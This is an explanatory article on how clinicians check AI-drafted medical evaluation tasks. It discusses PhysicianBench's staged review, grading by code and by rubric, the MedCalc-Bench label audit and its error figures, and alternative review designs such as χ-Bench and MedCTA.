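# How clinicians check AI-drafted medical evaluation tasks: staged review, revision by an AI agent, and when to stop

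## Why language models draft medical evaluation tasks and clinicians check them

Researchers measure and compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Medical benchmarks mostly test large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on work that doctors do, such as reaching a diagnosis or choosing a dose. Doctors and researchers used to write these tasks themselves or take them from exams. Now a language model often writes the first version, including the answer key, and clinicians check and correct it before the task enters the benchmark.

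### From exam questions to health records

The early medical benchmarks were exams. MedQA, one of the most used, takes its multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing examination, so a computer can mark it in minutes and doctors know roughly what a pass means. The best models now have little or no room left to improve on it. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks and found that leading models scored 84–90% on exam-style questions. In September 2026, OpenEvidence's model Darwin answered every MedQA question correctly (Bruce, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, 2026).

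High scores on medical exam questions are weak evidence of how models perform in practice. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI) likened relying on them to judging a driver by the written test alone, and cited a review in which only 5% of evaluations used real patient data. On the benchmarks that Gong and colleagues class as practice-based, success rates ranged from 45% to 69%. The tests and metrics differ, so these rates can't simply be subtracted from the exam scores, but models clearly did worse on the practical work.

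One response was to test models in open conversation. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. A free-text reply has no single right letter to match, so the grader needs a rubric. A rubric criterion is one written statement, usually with points attached, that a response either meets or does not; for HealthBench, 262 physicians in 26 specialties developed them. The arithmetic is simple. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), Shah, Hines and colleagues give each criterion a weight *w* and let the grader assign a satisfaction *s* between 0 and 1, which allows for partial credit. The score is then

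100 × (sum of *w* × *s*) ÷ (sum of *w*).

If a response fully meets criteria worth 5 and 2 points but misses one worth 3, it scores 70%. Some schemes also subtract points. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), a report on a Chinese medical model, describes experts giving criteria weights from −10 to 10.

The newest benchmarks require models to take actions. An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, so it can look up a laboratory result or place an order as well as write about one. "Chatbots say things. AI agents can do things," the physician Jonathan Chen explained in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025). His group's MedAgentBench has 300 physician-written tasks in a virtual electronic health record with 100 patient profiles. Most are single steps, such as fetching one value. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), which Chen's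 group published in May 2026, combines steps into complete pieces of work. It has 100 tasks in 21 specialties, adapted from real consultations, and each takes an average of 27 tool calls.

Longer tasks expose failures that a final answer hides. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026) therefore argue in *How to benchmark medical AI agents* for assessing reasoning and the safety of the process. Results from a newer benchmark, *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), support their argument. It contains 333 simulated consultations in which a model questions a patient, requests tests and records a diagnosis. Claude Opus 5 did best of the 31 models tested. It diagnosed 90.7% of cases correctly but met every requirement in only 29.4%, while GPT-6 Astra met them all in 24.3%. Chen's group is also preparing a benchmark, described in HealthRex's *SimEHR*, in which agents operate the health record's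 own screens by mouse and keyboard.

### What one task contains

Task artifacts are the files that make up a task: the instruction, the patient record, the reference solution and the grading criteria. The reference solution is the answer or course of action that the benchmark treats as correct. Liu and colleagues show an example task on the PhysicianBench website.

The task concerns adrenal insufficiency, in which the body makes too little of the hormone cortisol and the patient takes hydrocortisone to replace it. The agent plays the role of an endocrinologist. A patient has written to report fatigue, unstable blood pressure, a fast heartbeat and poor appetite, and she wants to know whether her dose is right. The agent must review her record, assess the dose, propose a change if she needs one, address the blood pressure and save a written plan.

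The record is for a 69-year-old woman who takes 10 mg in the morning and 5 mg in the evening. Her problem list has only "adrenal insufficiency, unspecified", but the right treatment depends on the cause. In the primary form, the adrenal glands themselves fail, and a second drug, fludrocortisone, may be appropriate. She has the secondary form, and fludrocortisone could raise her blood pressure and overload her with fluid. The word "secondary" appears in a note of a telephone call from early June 2022, so an agent that reads only the coded diagnoses will miss it.

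The reference solution follows from this, and the grading criteria show its outline. Her dose of 15 mg a day is at the low end of the usual 15–25 mg, her symptoms are consistent with too low a dose, she needs a referral to cardiology, and the plan should not include fludrocortisone. The task has six checkpoints, or separately graded steps, and an agent must pass all of them to pass the task.

| Checkpoint | What the agent must do | Grader |
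|---|---|---|
| Data retrieval | Find the cause of the deficiency, current doses, recent hormone results, and trends in blood pressure and heart rate | Code and language model |
| Adequacy of the dose | Recognise that 15 mg is at the low end, link it to the symptoms, and tell primary from secondary | Language model |
| Dose adjustment | Propose specific new morning and evening doses, with reasons | Language model |
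| Cardiology referral | Create the referral order in the record | Code |
| Contingency plan | Write down what happens if the symptoms persist | Language model |
| Documentation | Cover every required element and avoid unsafe advice such as fludrocortisone | Language model |

### Grading by code, by a language model, or by both

Code can grade a step when the right action leaves a trace in the record. To check the referral, a script searches the record for a new cardiology order after the run. For a prescription, it compares the drug, dose and frequency with the expected values. Describing the action well earns no credit. When Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, attempted the hydrocortisone task, it mentioned a cardiology referral in its plan but never created the order. It also mistook the deficiency for a primary one and recommended fludrocortisone. It passed two of six checkpoints.

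The weakness of grading with code is that it can accept a correct value reached by faulty reasoning. Mantravadi, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026) require the agent's output to match the correct value exactly in *ART*, a benchmark of 600 health-record tasks. They concede that an agent may search the wrong time window and still get the right number.

When the answer is an argument or a clinical note, a language model grades it. In PhysicianBench, the model uses a rubric that lists the required clinical elements, the steps for checking them, and the conditions for a pass, a partial pass and a fail. This kind of grading can be very consistent. When Shah and colleagues repeated their automated scoring with clinician-written rubrics, the median difference between runs was zero. But a model will apply a bad rubric just as consistently, so consistent scores can still be wrong.

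The mixed method splits the checking between code and a language model. For example, the agent may have to report a CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, which estimates stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. Code computes the correct score from the patient's age, sex and diagnoses, a language model extracts the agent's score from its free-text answer, and code compares the two.

In the hydrocortisone task, a language model is the only grader for four of the six checkpoints. Most of the result therefore depends on how the rubrics are worded.

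### Why models draft and clinicians still check

Much of the work of writing a medical evaluation task and keeping its parts consistent is clerical, and language models do it fast. PhysicianBench has 670 checkpoints across 100 tasks, nearly seven per task. Each checkpoint needs its own script or rubric, and has to agree with the task's instruction, patient record and reference solution. Liu and colleagues shifted dates and altered clinical values in the records to protect patients' privacy, so the solution has to match the altered record, not the original. If a clinician then corrects a dose in the solution, the instruction and two of the checkpoints may need the same correction.

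Clinicians' hours are scarce as well. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) says that case-specific rubrics are more precise than general ones, but that annotation cost limits their use at scale. Shah and colleagues went through 5,797 rubrics to get 3,060 that passed validation. A rubric passed only if, in every run, the automated scorer rated the note that the rubric's author thought best above the one the author thought worst. Model-written rubrics cost roughly a thousandth as much as clinician-written ones.

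The model's rubrics also ranked notes about as a clinician's would. In the later experiments, agreement between clinicians' rubrics and the model's reached 0.42–0.46 on Kendall's tau, a rank correlation on which 1 means identical order, compared with 0.38–0.43 between two clinicians. This is a weaker reason to rely on the model than it seems, because Shah and colleagues attribute part of the result to the notes having become so uniformly good that little was left to rank. Their rubrics also measure how faithfully a note records a visit, which is much easier to specify than the right treatment for a woman with secondary adrenal insufficiency.

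Projects differ in how much of the work they give to a language model. In ART, a model rephrased the instructions, while the laboratory values came unchanged from patient records, and clinicians checked a subset of the tasks. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a model turns physicians' written advice into rubric criteria, which an automated grader then applies. PhysicianBench goes further and uses a language model to help draft the task artifacts around a specialist's real advice.

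Clinicians check the drafts because a wrong reference solution affects every system that takes the test. If the draft gives the wrong dose, an agent that gives the correct one loses the point, and an agent that repeats the mistake gains it. *Baichuan-M2* reports that model-generated rubrics were too uniform from case to case and that some missed core points, so clinical experts selected and weighted the criteria. MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether models can compute medical risk scores from patient notes, relied on GPT-4 in producing its answer key. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an audit of that key, argues that such labels need systematic verification whichever model produced them, because even the strongest models make errors on clinical tasks.

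Models have improved since GPT-4, but the KlinikeBench results are still a reason for caution. A model that names the right disease nine times in ten still leaves out required questions or tests in most consultations, and similar omissions would make a set of checkpoints incomplete. The comparison is not quite fair to the drafting model, which in PhysicianBench starts from a specialist's answer and does not have to solve the case unaided. But a specialist's answer leaves plenty to decide. Competent endocrinologists might all refer this patient to cardiology at once, or some might adjust the hydrocortisone first and wait. The checkpoint allows only one of these choices, and deciding whether it should takes clinical judgement.

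### Author, reviewer and grader

Clinicians do three jobs around a medical benchmark, and published descriptions often run them together.

For KlinikeBench, 35 clinicians in Canada and China wrote the tasks. They chose the disease, wrote the patient's persona and set the requirements, while a language model helped with wording and format. The clinicians then watched simulated consultations and revised whatever went wrong.

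A grader scores answers to a finished task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) collects 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to responses from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. A grader can score every answer correctly without learning that the task itself was flawed.

The reviewer decides whether a model-drafted task is fit to use. Eleven clinicians did this for PhysicianBench. Liu and colleagues call them "second-tier reviewers" because a specialist had already answered each case. The reviewers' job was to check that the drafted files were faithful to that answer, made clinical sense and introduced no danger to patients. AI-drafted tasks depend on this role more than on the other two, because the reviewer may be the only clinician who reads the finished files.

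A claim of clinician validation can refer to any of these jobs. Fang and colleagues compare benchmarks in a table, where the column for clinician verification includes exam answer keys, task authoring and ratings of dialogue. The entry for KlinikeBench itself is a survey in which thirty clinicians rated how realistic the patient conversations were, but not whether the required tests were the right ones. Liu and colleagues describe their tasks as "both authored and independently reviewed by physicians". The physician authored the original consultation, and a language model helped to write the files.

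A PhysicianBench task begins with an electronic consultation, in which a primary care doctor sent a question to a specialist, who read the chart and wrote back with advice. A language model helps turn that exchange into task artifacts. A clinician reviews them with a checklist, choosing a verdict on each item and writing comments. A revising agent, also a language model, turns the comments into edits and records each one as a diff, which shows the text before and after the change. The clinician then approves or rejects each edit. If any edit is rejected, the task goes back to the revising agent. The task enters the benchmark once no edit remains rejected or pending.

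## What makes a clinical task valid, and how machine drafts go wrong

A clinical task is valid if an agent that does the work well passes and an agent that does it badly fails. To achieve this, the task must meet five conditions. It must be faithful to the case it came from. Its reference solution must be clinically correct. The record must contain what an agent needs to reach that solution. The grading criteria must accept every acceptable answer. Finally, the task must never reward harmful care. A draft can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the other four, so a reviewer has to check each one.

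### Five conditions and how each can fail alone

Suppose the specialist in the hydrocortisone case had advised a larger morning dose, but the drafting model wrote a solution adding a third dose in the afternoon. Other endocrinologists might accept either plan. But the specialist never advised the afternoon dose, so the draft is unfaithful even if nothing else is wrong with it.

A draft can also follow its source exactly and still be wrong about medicine. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, found an example in MedCalc-Bench. APACHE II, a score of how ill an intensive care patient is, gives points for poor transfer of oxygen from the lungs to the blood. The answer key gave four points once the measurement passed 349 mmHg, but the established rule gives three points from 350 to 499 and four only from 500. A model that read the note correctly and applied the established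 rule would therefore get a different score from the key when the measurement was between 350 and 499.

In PhysicianBench, the privacy measures could make a task unanswerable. Liu and colleagues removed randomly selected diagnoses, drugs and procedures from the records, added irrelevant ones, and used a language model to rewrite the clinical notes. If the rewriting had dropped the word "secondary" from the hydrocortisone patient's telephone note, the reference solution would still be right for her and agree with the specialist, but an agent could not have reliably reached it.

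Grading can fail even when everything before it is sound. Wang and colleagues found 45 MedCalc-Bench items with negative answers where the limits on accepted answers were reversed, for example a lower limit of −4 and an upper limit of −5. No number is both above −4 and below −5, so the benchmark marked every answer wrong, including the right one. The questions about QTc, a measurement of heart rhythm, asked for answers in seconds, but the answer key was in milliseconds.

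Grading can also be too generous. MedCalc-Bench accepts a numerical answer within 5% of the key. In one case a model used the wrong formula to correct a sodium level and got 135.4. The right answer was 137.2, but the benchmark accepted anything from 130.4 to 144.1, so the model's answer passed. When Wang and colleagues graded the formula, the extracted values and the arithmetic separately, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

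Safety needs its own check because a grader that accepts every good answer may also accept a dangerous one. If the last rubric of the hydrocortisone task did not rule out fludrocortisone, an agent that raised the dose correctly and ordered the referral could pass the checkpoint even if it also added fludrocortisone. Liu and colleagues revised or excluded tasks in which a reviewer saw possible harm to the patient.

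The conditions sometimes conflict. The hydrocortisone record dates from 2022, and guidelines change. If a specialist's advice has since become outdated, a draft that follows it faithfully is no longer clinically correct, and the reviewer has to decide which condition to prioritize.

### The audit of MedCalc-Bench

The most detailed measurements of how often machine-made answer keys are wrong come from MedCalc-Bench, a much simpler benchmark than PhysicianBench. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) paired patient notes from published case reports with questions about 55 medical scores and formulas. GPT-3.5 matched the notes to the questions. GPT-4 then extracted the features each formula needs, such as age, symptoms and laboratory values, and the researchers' scripts calculated the answers from those features. The researchers reviewed the 1,047 test items by hand, so the errors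 described below are ones they missed.

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* describes a three-phase audit. In the first phase, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of mid-2025, examined each test label along with the note, the question, the features GPT-4 had extracted and the rule behind the score. It could search the web for the correct rule. The researchers ran it five times per item and counted a label as a likely error if at least four runs found a clinically meaningful fault. This flagged 279 labels (26.6%) across 40 of the 55 calculators. A physician picked seven flagged labels in his own field and agreed with the model's criticism of all seven.

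In the second phase, the same model recomputed the scores blind, seeing only the note and the question, so the original label could not influence its answer. It could look up the scoring rule, run code, or answer that the note did not allow a score. For 887 items, the five runs agreed well enough to yield a new label. The new label differed from the original by more than 5% for 220 of these items, and for another 66 the model found that no score was possible. These 286 suspect labels are 27.3% of the whole test set if the 160 items without a new label are counted as correct, and 32% of the 887 items with one.

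In the third phase, three physicians on the research team answered 50 items on which the original and recomputed labels disagreed most. One physician worked out each answer without seeing either label. The physicians' answers matched the recomputed label on 37 items (74%) and the original on 10 (20%).

### Three kinds of error

Some labels were wrong because GPT-4 misread the note. One patient came to the emergency department with dangerously acidic blood, and the task was to calculate his anion gap, which rises when acid builds up. The uncorrected gap is sodium minus chloride minus bicarbonate, or 136 − 101 − 5 = 30, which is clearly raised. The task required a correction for albumin, a blood protein, but the note gave no albumin level, and GPT-4 mistook the haemoglobin, 17.1 g/dL, for the albumin. The usual correction adds 2.5 for every g/dL that albumin is below 4, so an albumin of 17.1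 subtracts 32.75. The answer key therefore listed his anion gap as −2.75.

Other labels came from a wrong formula. The Glasgow Coma Scale rates consciousness by adding points for eye opening, speech and movement, and the script counted one feature twice. People wrote these scripts, not GPT-4. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, checked the code for all 55 calculators and fixed more than 20 errors. In one, an index of chronic illness gave no patient any points for liver disease because the script misspelled the term. An error like this affects every item that depends on the faulty code, whereas a misread value affects only one. Some of his corrections are updates, such as replacing a liver score with a newer version, and it is debatable whether the older version was an error.

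The third kind is a question with no answer. High blood sugar draws water into the blood and dilutes its sodium, and a standard formula estimates what the sodium would be without the dilution. One MedCalc-Bench question required this correction for a woman whose glucose was 33 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. The script multiplied the difference from 100 by 0.024, as the formula requires, and changed her sodium from 141 to 139.392. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is meaningless because she had no high blood sugar to correct for.

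GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones draft better. Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had six models from late 2025 write difficult multiple-choice questions in the style of specialist exams. A panel of the same six models judged whether each question was logically sound and medically accurate. The panel could reject a question for contradicting itself, marking the wrong option as correct, leaving out necessary information or having several defensible answers. It judged 94.8% of GPT-5.1's questions valid but only 46.0% of DeepSeek-V3.2's, so the choice of drafting model matters a great deal.

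Physicians later flagged 17 of 90 questions that had passed the panel, and another physician, with access to the AI tool OpenEvidence, upheld the marked answer on all 17. This is encouraging for the strongest drafting models, but confirming that an answer is right does not rule out a second right answer. A PhysicianBench task also has many more parts that can be wrong than an exam question, which is a few lines long.

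### What bad labels did to scores and training

Errors in the original labels lowered the models' scores. The audit tested four frontier models in February 2026 on the 887 items with new labels. They scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels, and the same answers scored 16 to 23 points higher against the corrected ones. Part of this rise could be an artefact, because Gemini produced most of the corrected labels, and a model that makes the same mistake as Gemini gets credit for it. But the direction of the change is hard to dispute, because the original labels include errors such as negative anion gaps.

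Even if every answer in its key were correct, MedCalc-Bench would measure something narrower than clinical skill. Krohn-Grimberghe added the formula to each question, since a doctor could look it up on a calculator website, and one mid-range model's score rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. Much of the difficulty had been remembering formulas. The five conditions apply to one task at a time, so a set of tasks can each be valid and together still test the wrong thing.

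Developers also train models on benchmark labels, so label errors can spread to the models. The auditors trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each answer that matches the label. The only difference was that one copy learned from the original labels and the other from the recomputed ones. On the 50 items that physicians had answered, both copies scored 28% before training. Afterward, the copy trained on the original labels scored 38.4% and the other scored 51.9%.

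That gap is close to a worst case, because the 50 items are the ones on which the two sets of labels differ most. On all 887 items, the gap was 8.7 points, measured against labels from the same source as one copy's training labels. It was only about one point on MedQA and two later versions of MedCalc-Bench, so bad labels do harm training, but mostly on the task they were written for. The audit repeated the comparison with nine combinations of training settings, and training on the recomputed labels gave better results each time.

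### What the 20% and 74% cannot be used for

The 20% and 74% figures come from the most contested items, so they don't measure the overall accuracy of MedCalc-Bench's original and recomputed labels. The two sets of labels agree on 601 of the 1,047 test items. An appendix to the audit extrapolates to the whole test set, estimating an average error of at least 19.8% for the original labels and at most 9.3% for the new ones. This estimate assumes that the 50 items represent all 286 suspect ones, although the researchers chose them from a list ranked by disagreement. It also treats the 160 items without a new label as if the two labels agreed on them.

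The 74% agreement also can't show that a model labels as reliably as a physician. Only one physician answered each item, so we can't tell how often a second would have given the same answer. The 13 mismatches may be mistakes by the model, mistakes by the physician, or cases where both answers are defensible.

"Roughly a quarter" is a fair summary of the error rate, because even "at least 27%" is uncertain. The audit's second phase flagged any difference above 5%, so a score of 4 against a score of 5 counted as a probable error. The third phase allowed a one-point difference on most whole-number scores, so some labels that the audit counts as suspect would have passed its own later test. The physicians' answers also matched the original labels on 10 of the 50 flagged items. If one in five of all 286 suspect labels were right, the error rate would fall to about 22%. The 160 unresolved items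 are probably harder, which would raise the rate.

Gemini did the work in both phases, so the similarity between 26.6% and 27.3% doesn't confirm either figure. If Gemini consistently misapplies a scoring rule, the same error will appear in all ten runs. The two phases may also have flagged different labels despite their similar totals.

Studies that used other methods provide better support. Wang and colleagues removed 108 of 1,048 items after a review by clinicians. That share, 10.3%, is lower partly because the clinicians examined only items that already looked questionable. The team later sampled 50 items for another exercise, found more faulty labels, and ended up with 46 items. Researchers have begun to switch to a corrected release, as *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) does, but problems remain. Krohn-Grimberghe examined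 the last 58 answers that a strong model got wrong on the release called Verified. He attributed 19 to faulty labels or grading and found another 10 too ambiguous to settle.

### When no single answer is right

The physicians' comments in the audit suggest that many disputed items had no unique answer. Some notes follow a patient for months, and the question doesn't say whether to compute the score at admission, at the worst point or at discharge. Other answers depend on which guideline is used. For example, doctors compare opioids by converting each dose into the equivalent amount of morphine. For someone taking 80 mg of methadone a day, the conversion factor is 12 in older US guidance and 4.7 in current guidance, so the answer is either 960 mg or 376 mg. The current guidance also includes a warning that the conversion is unreliable at high doses. Some states still appear to use the older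 figures.

The best remedy here is to rewrite the question to name the time point or the guideline. HealthBench offers some evidence that this would help. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 29,511 cases in which two or more physicians judged whether a model's reply met a criterion. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty.

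Clearer questions may help only a little, since these categories explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The doctors were also judging replies, so the result doesn't mean that they agree about uncertain treatments. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can agree that a reply explains the uncertainty well.

Clinicians will still disagree about some decisions however carefully the task is worded, such as when to refer the hydrocortisone patient to cardiology. If referring immediately and waiting are both good medicine, grading against a single reference solution partly tests whether the agent shares one specialist's habits.

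One option, which the audit recommends, is to keep unanswerable questions and change their label to "N/A", so that a model earns the point by declining to answer. This works for the sodium question, where any number would be wrong, but not for the referral, because the patient has written in with symptoms and her doctor has to do something.

Another option is to accept several answers. The referral checkpoint could pass an agent that orders the referral now, or one that adjusts the dose and states when it would refer. Its grader would then have to read the plan as well as search for an order. Borgohain and Mariathas favour keeping the full spread of physicians' answers, which would let a benchmark distinguish a wrong answer from one that a minority of doctors would give. I expect this to be the fairest approach for treatment decisions, but it requires several clinicians to answer each task,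 and the list of acceptable answers must still exclude unsafe ones.

The last option is to drop the task, as Wang and colleagues did with their 108 items. Prem and colleagues likewise excluded any question on which their six judges split evenly. Dropping tasks takes little work and removes real errors, but it also makes a benchmark easier. All six judges gave top marks for medical accuracy to only 79 of the 300 final questions. The six models averaged 98.3% on those, compared with 91.2% on the 232 questions that a majority rated as highly. Four of the six models were also more likely to give top marks to questions they had answered correctly. PhysicianBench consists of cases in which a primary care doctor was unsure enough to ask a specialist, so dropping every contested task could remove many of the cases it is meant to test.

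## The first review: what a clinician with a checklist can and cannot see

Liu and colleagues built the 100 tasks in PhysicianBench from a pool of 185 electronic consultations at Stanford. They chose cases from many specialties and kept those that needed at least two steps of reasoning and more than one kind of data, such as laboratory results and clinical notes. They don't say how many of the other 85 were too simple and how many a clinician rejected, so we can't tell from the drop from 185 to 100 how strict the review was.

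A clinician reviewed each draft using a checklist tailored to the task. The screen showed the instruction and summaries of the reference solution and the patient's data, and the clinician could open the full record as a spreadsheet. A record can be long. The hydrocortisone patient, for example, has 47 entries on her problem list and 13 active prescriptions. A review took about 20 minutes.

For each item, the clinician picked a verdict from a short list, such as "Clear", "Ambiguous" or "Missing context" for the instruction. Any verdict other than the favourable one required a written justification, which gave the revising agent something specific to act on. But this also made it quicker to approve an item than to criticise it, since approval took only one click. The form also didn't show what the clinician had checked before choosing "Clear", so it would look the same whether they had compared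 every dose with the record or only skimmed the summary.

### The checklist, item by item

Liu and colleagues describe the checklist differently in the main text and the appendix. The main text lists four dimensions: clarity of the instruction, clinical accuracy, validity of the checkpoints, and consistency with the record. The appendix lists five: clarity, clinical reasoning, completeness, patient safety, and consistency with the record. Reasoning, completeness and safety could all count as clinical accuracy, but the appendix has no item for the checkpoints. The hydrocortisone task can illustrate each of the six distinct items.

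**Clarity.** An instruction should have only one correct interpretation. The abridged instruction in Liu and colleagues' paper tells the agent to develop a plan with a dose adjustment, laboratory tests and referrals, and save it to a file. An agent could reasonably conclude that naming the cardiology referral in the plan is enough, but the checkpoint requires an order in the record. Although the general prompt tells agents to place orders with their tools, a careful reviewer might still have chosen "Ambiguous" and asked for the word "order". When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed checkpoints of this kind, they had usually described the right action without carrying it out. Unclear instructions could have caused some of those failures.

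**Clinical reasoning.** The patient's cortisol was 20.4 mcg/dL, a normal level for someone who takes no medication. But she takes hydrocortisone, which is cortisol, so the test partly measures her tablets. If the draft solution used this result as proof that her dose was adequate, an internist reading the solution could spot the mistake.

**Completeness.** This patient's body can't make extra cortisol during a fever or an operation, as a healthy body would, so she has to take extra hydrocortisone then. A solution that leaves this out is incomplete even if everything in it is correct.

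**Patient safety.** If the solution told her to stop hydrocortisone for several days so that the laboratory could repeat her hormone tests, she could go into shock.

The reviewer can check a solution against the record by looking up each value it cites. For example, if the specialist had cited a sodium of 133 and the record, altered for privacy, has 135.1, a solution that still cites 133 is wrong for this patient. Finding a relevant fact that the solution doesn't mention is much harder, because the reviewer has to search the whole record.

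A checkpoint in a rubric may be invalid because it rejects acceptable treatment. For example, it might accept only 15 mg in the morning and 5 mg in the evening, and fail an agent that spread the same 20 mg over three doses, which many endocrinologists would consider equally good.

The checklist needs a separate item for the checkpoints because the reference solution affects scores only through them. A reviewer who followed the appendix's list could approve an excellent solution without judging whether the checkpoints match it. Liu and colleagues say elsewhere that reviewers verified the checkpoints, so the clinicians probably saw them in some form, but people tend to read a file less closely when they don't have to give a verdict on it. The project's website adds to the uncertainty because Liu and colleagues call the rubrics "clinician-written" there, while in the paper they describe a language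 model helping to draft the task files.

The error analysis shows how much the benchmark's results depend on this item. Failures of clinical reasoning make up about half of all failed checkpoints. In the two models that Liu and colleagues examined closely, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, most of these failures were omissions. The agent had the right general idea but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a warning that the rubric required. It rarely reached a wrong conclusion. An omission deserves a fail only if the missing element was essential, and a clinician has to decide that when reviewing the rubric.

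### Generalists checking specialists' answers

The panel suits that job reasonably well, because any of its members could notice that "raise the morning dose" had become "add an afternoon dose". The 11 clinicians were recruited through Stanford's networks and had 5 to 12 years of experience. Eight work in internal medicine and one each in cardiology, psychiatry and emergency medicine.

The checklist, however, doesn't match the job description. Neither version has an item on faithfulness to the specialist's answer, and Liu and colleagues don't list that answer among the things shown on the review screen. Reviewers judged whether the reasoning was medically correct and followed guidelines, and supplied the correct logic if it didn't, which comes close to forming a specialist opinion of their own.

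Liu and colleagues adapted the cases in ways that also required new judgements. They changed the roles and settings of many consultations to give agents more varied work. In the hydrocortisone task, the agent acts as an endocrinologist answering a patient's message, whereas the original specialist was advising another doctor. The specialist may never have considered some decisions the new version requires, such as what to tell the patient if her symptoms persist.

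The panel included clinicians from three of the 21 specialties, cardiology, psychiatry and internal medicine, which account for 17 of the 100 tasks. Family medicine, primary care and geriatrics, which overlap heavily with an internist's work, add 16. Most of the remaining tasks are in branches of internal medicine, such as endocrinology and haematology with ten tasks each. Internists train in these fields but don't have a specialist's experience of the difficult cases. Another 15 tasks fall outside internal medicine, in gynaecology, neurology, otolaryngology, urology and dermatology.

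Liu and colleagues don't say who reviewed which task. They could have given the heart cases to the cardiologist, but the panel had no endocrinologist. For most tasks, then, the reviewers were better able to catch a garbled draft than to catch a specialist's mistake or recognise an equally good alternative. An internist might also be unsure of the answer to the question that the primary care doctor had sent to the specialist.

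Generalists do have one advantage. Specialists write these replies for primary care doctors to act on, so an internist can readily tell when the advice is too vague to follow.

### Other ways to organise the review

Other projects have divided the checking differently between clinicians, technical staff and software. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on US healthcare administration, such as getting an insurer's permission for a scan. Claude Opus 4.7 drafts the cases. It must cite a source in the benchmark's rules for every rubric line and every required fact in the patient's chart, and software rejects drafts without these citations. Further automated checks confirm that the chart and rubric support each other and that a reference solution finishes properly in the simulator. These checks cut 523 candidates to 172 before clinicians reviewed them.

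The people who write the charts don't see the reference answer, which prevents a shortcut that a medical reviewer could easily miss. If a rubric gives credit for "failure of conservative treatment" and the chart contains the same phrase, an agent can earn the credit by copying it. After the charts are written, a separate clinician works through the task on the simulator's screens to confirm that someone in that role can complete it. A case that fails the privacy scan or the check for clinical realism goes back for rewriting and is removed if it fails again.

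This is the most thorough of the designs, but parts of it depend on the subject. Insurers write their rules down, so a program can confirm that a cited rule exists, but no comparable document settles when to refer the hydrocortisone patient. Chen and colleagues also settle disagreements by majority vote, which favors the paper's own authors, who hold five of the seven seats on the smallest possible panel. However, clinical disputes that the vote doesn't resolve go to a board-certified arbiter.

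Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *MedCTA*, built 107 tasks in which an agent interprets medical images using tools such as text recognition and web search. A model drafts the question and a sequence of steps that leads to the answer. Technical annotators run the steps and remove unnecessary or unreliable ones, and only then do clinicians check the image, the question, the steps and the answer. Two examples show what the checking caught:

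- The existing answer for a microscope image of gut tissue named the part of the colon it came from, which nobody could tell from the image. The clinicians had the claim removed.
- A chart about cancer spread listed markers such as CK-18, and the draft inferred the laboratory methods from those labels alone. The reviewers added a web search, because the inference needed knowledge that wasn't in the chart.

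The clinicians were blinded to the predictions of the models under test, so those predictions couldn't influence the reference answers. But they did see the steps that a model had drafted and the annotators had corrected, so the draft could still sway them.

In KlinikeBench, clinicians write the cases themselves. Fang and colleagues let them run the simulated consultations one turn at a time, mark a turn as correct, partial or wrong, then edit the case and run it again. Running the cases exposes problems that are hard to foresee from a written description, such as a patient who reveals too much too early or a requirement the agent cannot meet. But clinicians may be checking their own cases, and one who forgot an important question when writing could easily forget it again when reviewing.

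ART relies most on software. Automated checks compared every task with the patient record, but clinicians examined only a "representative subset" of the 600 tasks. Mantravadi and colleagues don't give the subset's size, which affects how many faulty tasks the clinicians could have missed. If clinicians check 60 tasks chosen at random and find no errors, the error rate across all 600 could still be as high as 5% (at 95% confidence), or about 30 faulty tasks.

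Sampling is more defensible for ART than it would be for PhysicianBench. Many ART tasks apply the same rule to different patients, for example whether a potassium level is low enough to need treatment, so a clinician who corrects the rule corrects all of them. PhysicianBench's tasks each come from a different consultation, so checking the hydrocortisone task gives little evidence about whether the next one is correct. Mantravadi and colleagues plan to reduce the clinicians' share further by having medical language models check every task first and sending clinicians only those on which the models had low confidence. Clinicians would then not see the tasks that the models had judged wrongly but with high confidence.

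### Defects that careful reading finds

Checklists work well for defects that a reviewer can name and locate, such as a wrong dose in the solution or an instruction with two meanings. Liu and colleagues don't report how many defects their reviewers found. The nearest figures come from programming, where *CodeAssay* (2026) scored 138 draft tasks on five dimensions and found at least one defect in 87. The dimensions included whether the reference solution was correct, whether the description was clear, and whether the tests were adequate, which is the counterpart of checkpoint validity. The auditors also wrote incorrect solutions to check that the tests would reject them, so they may not have found all 87 defective tasks by reading alone.

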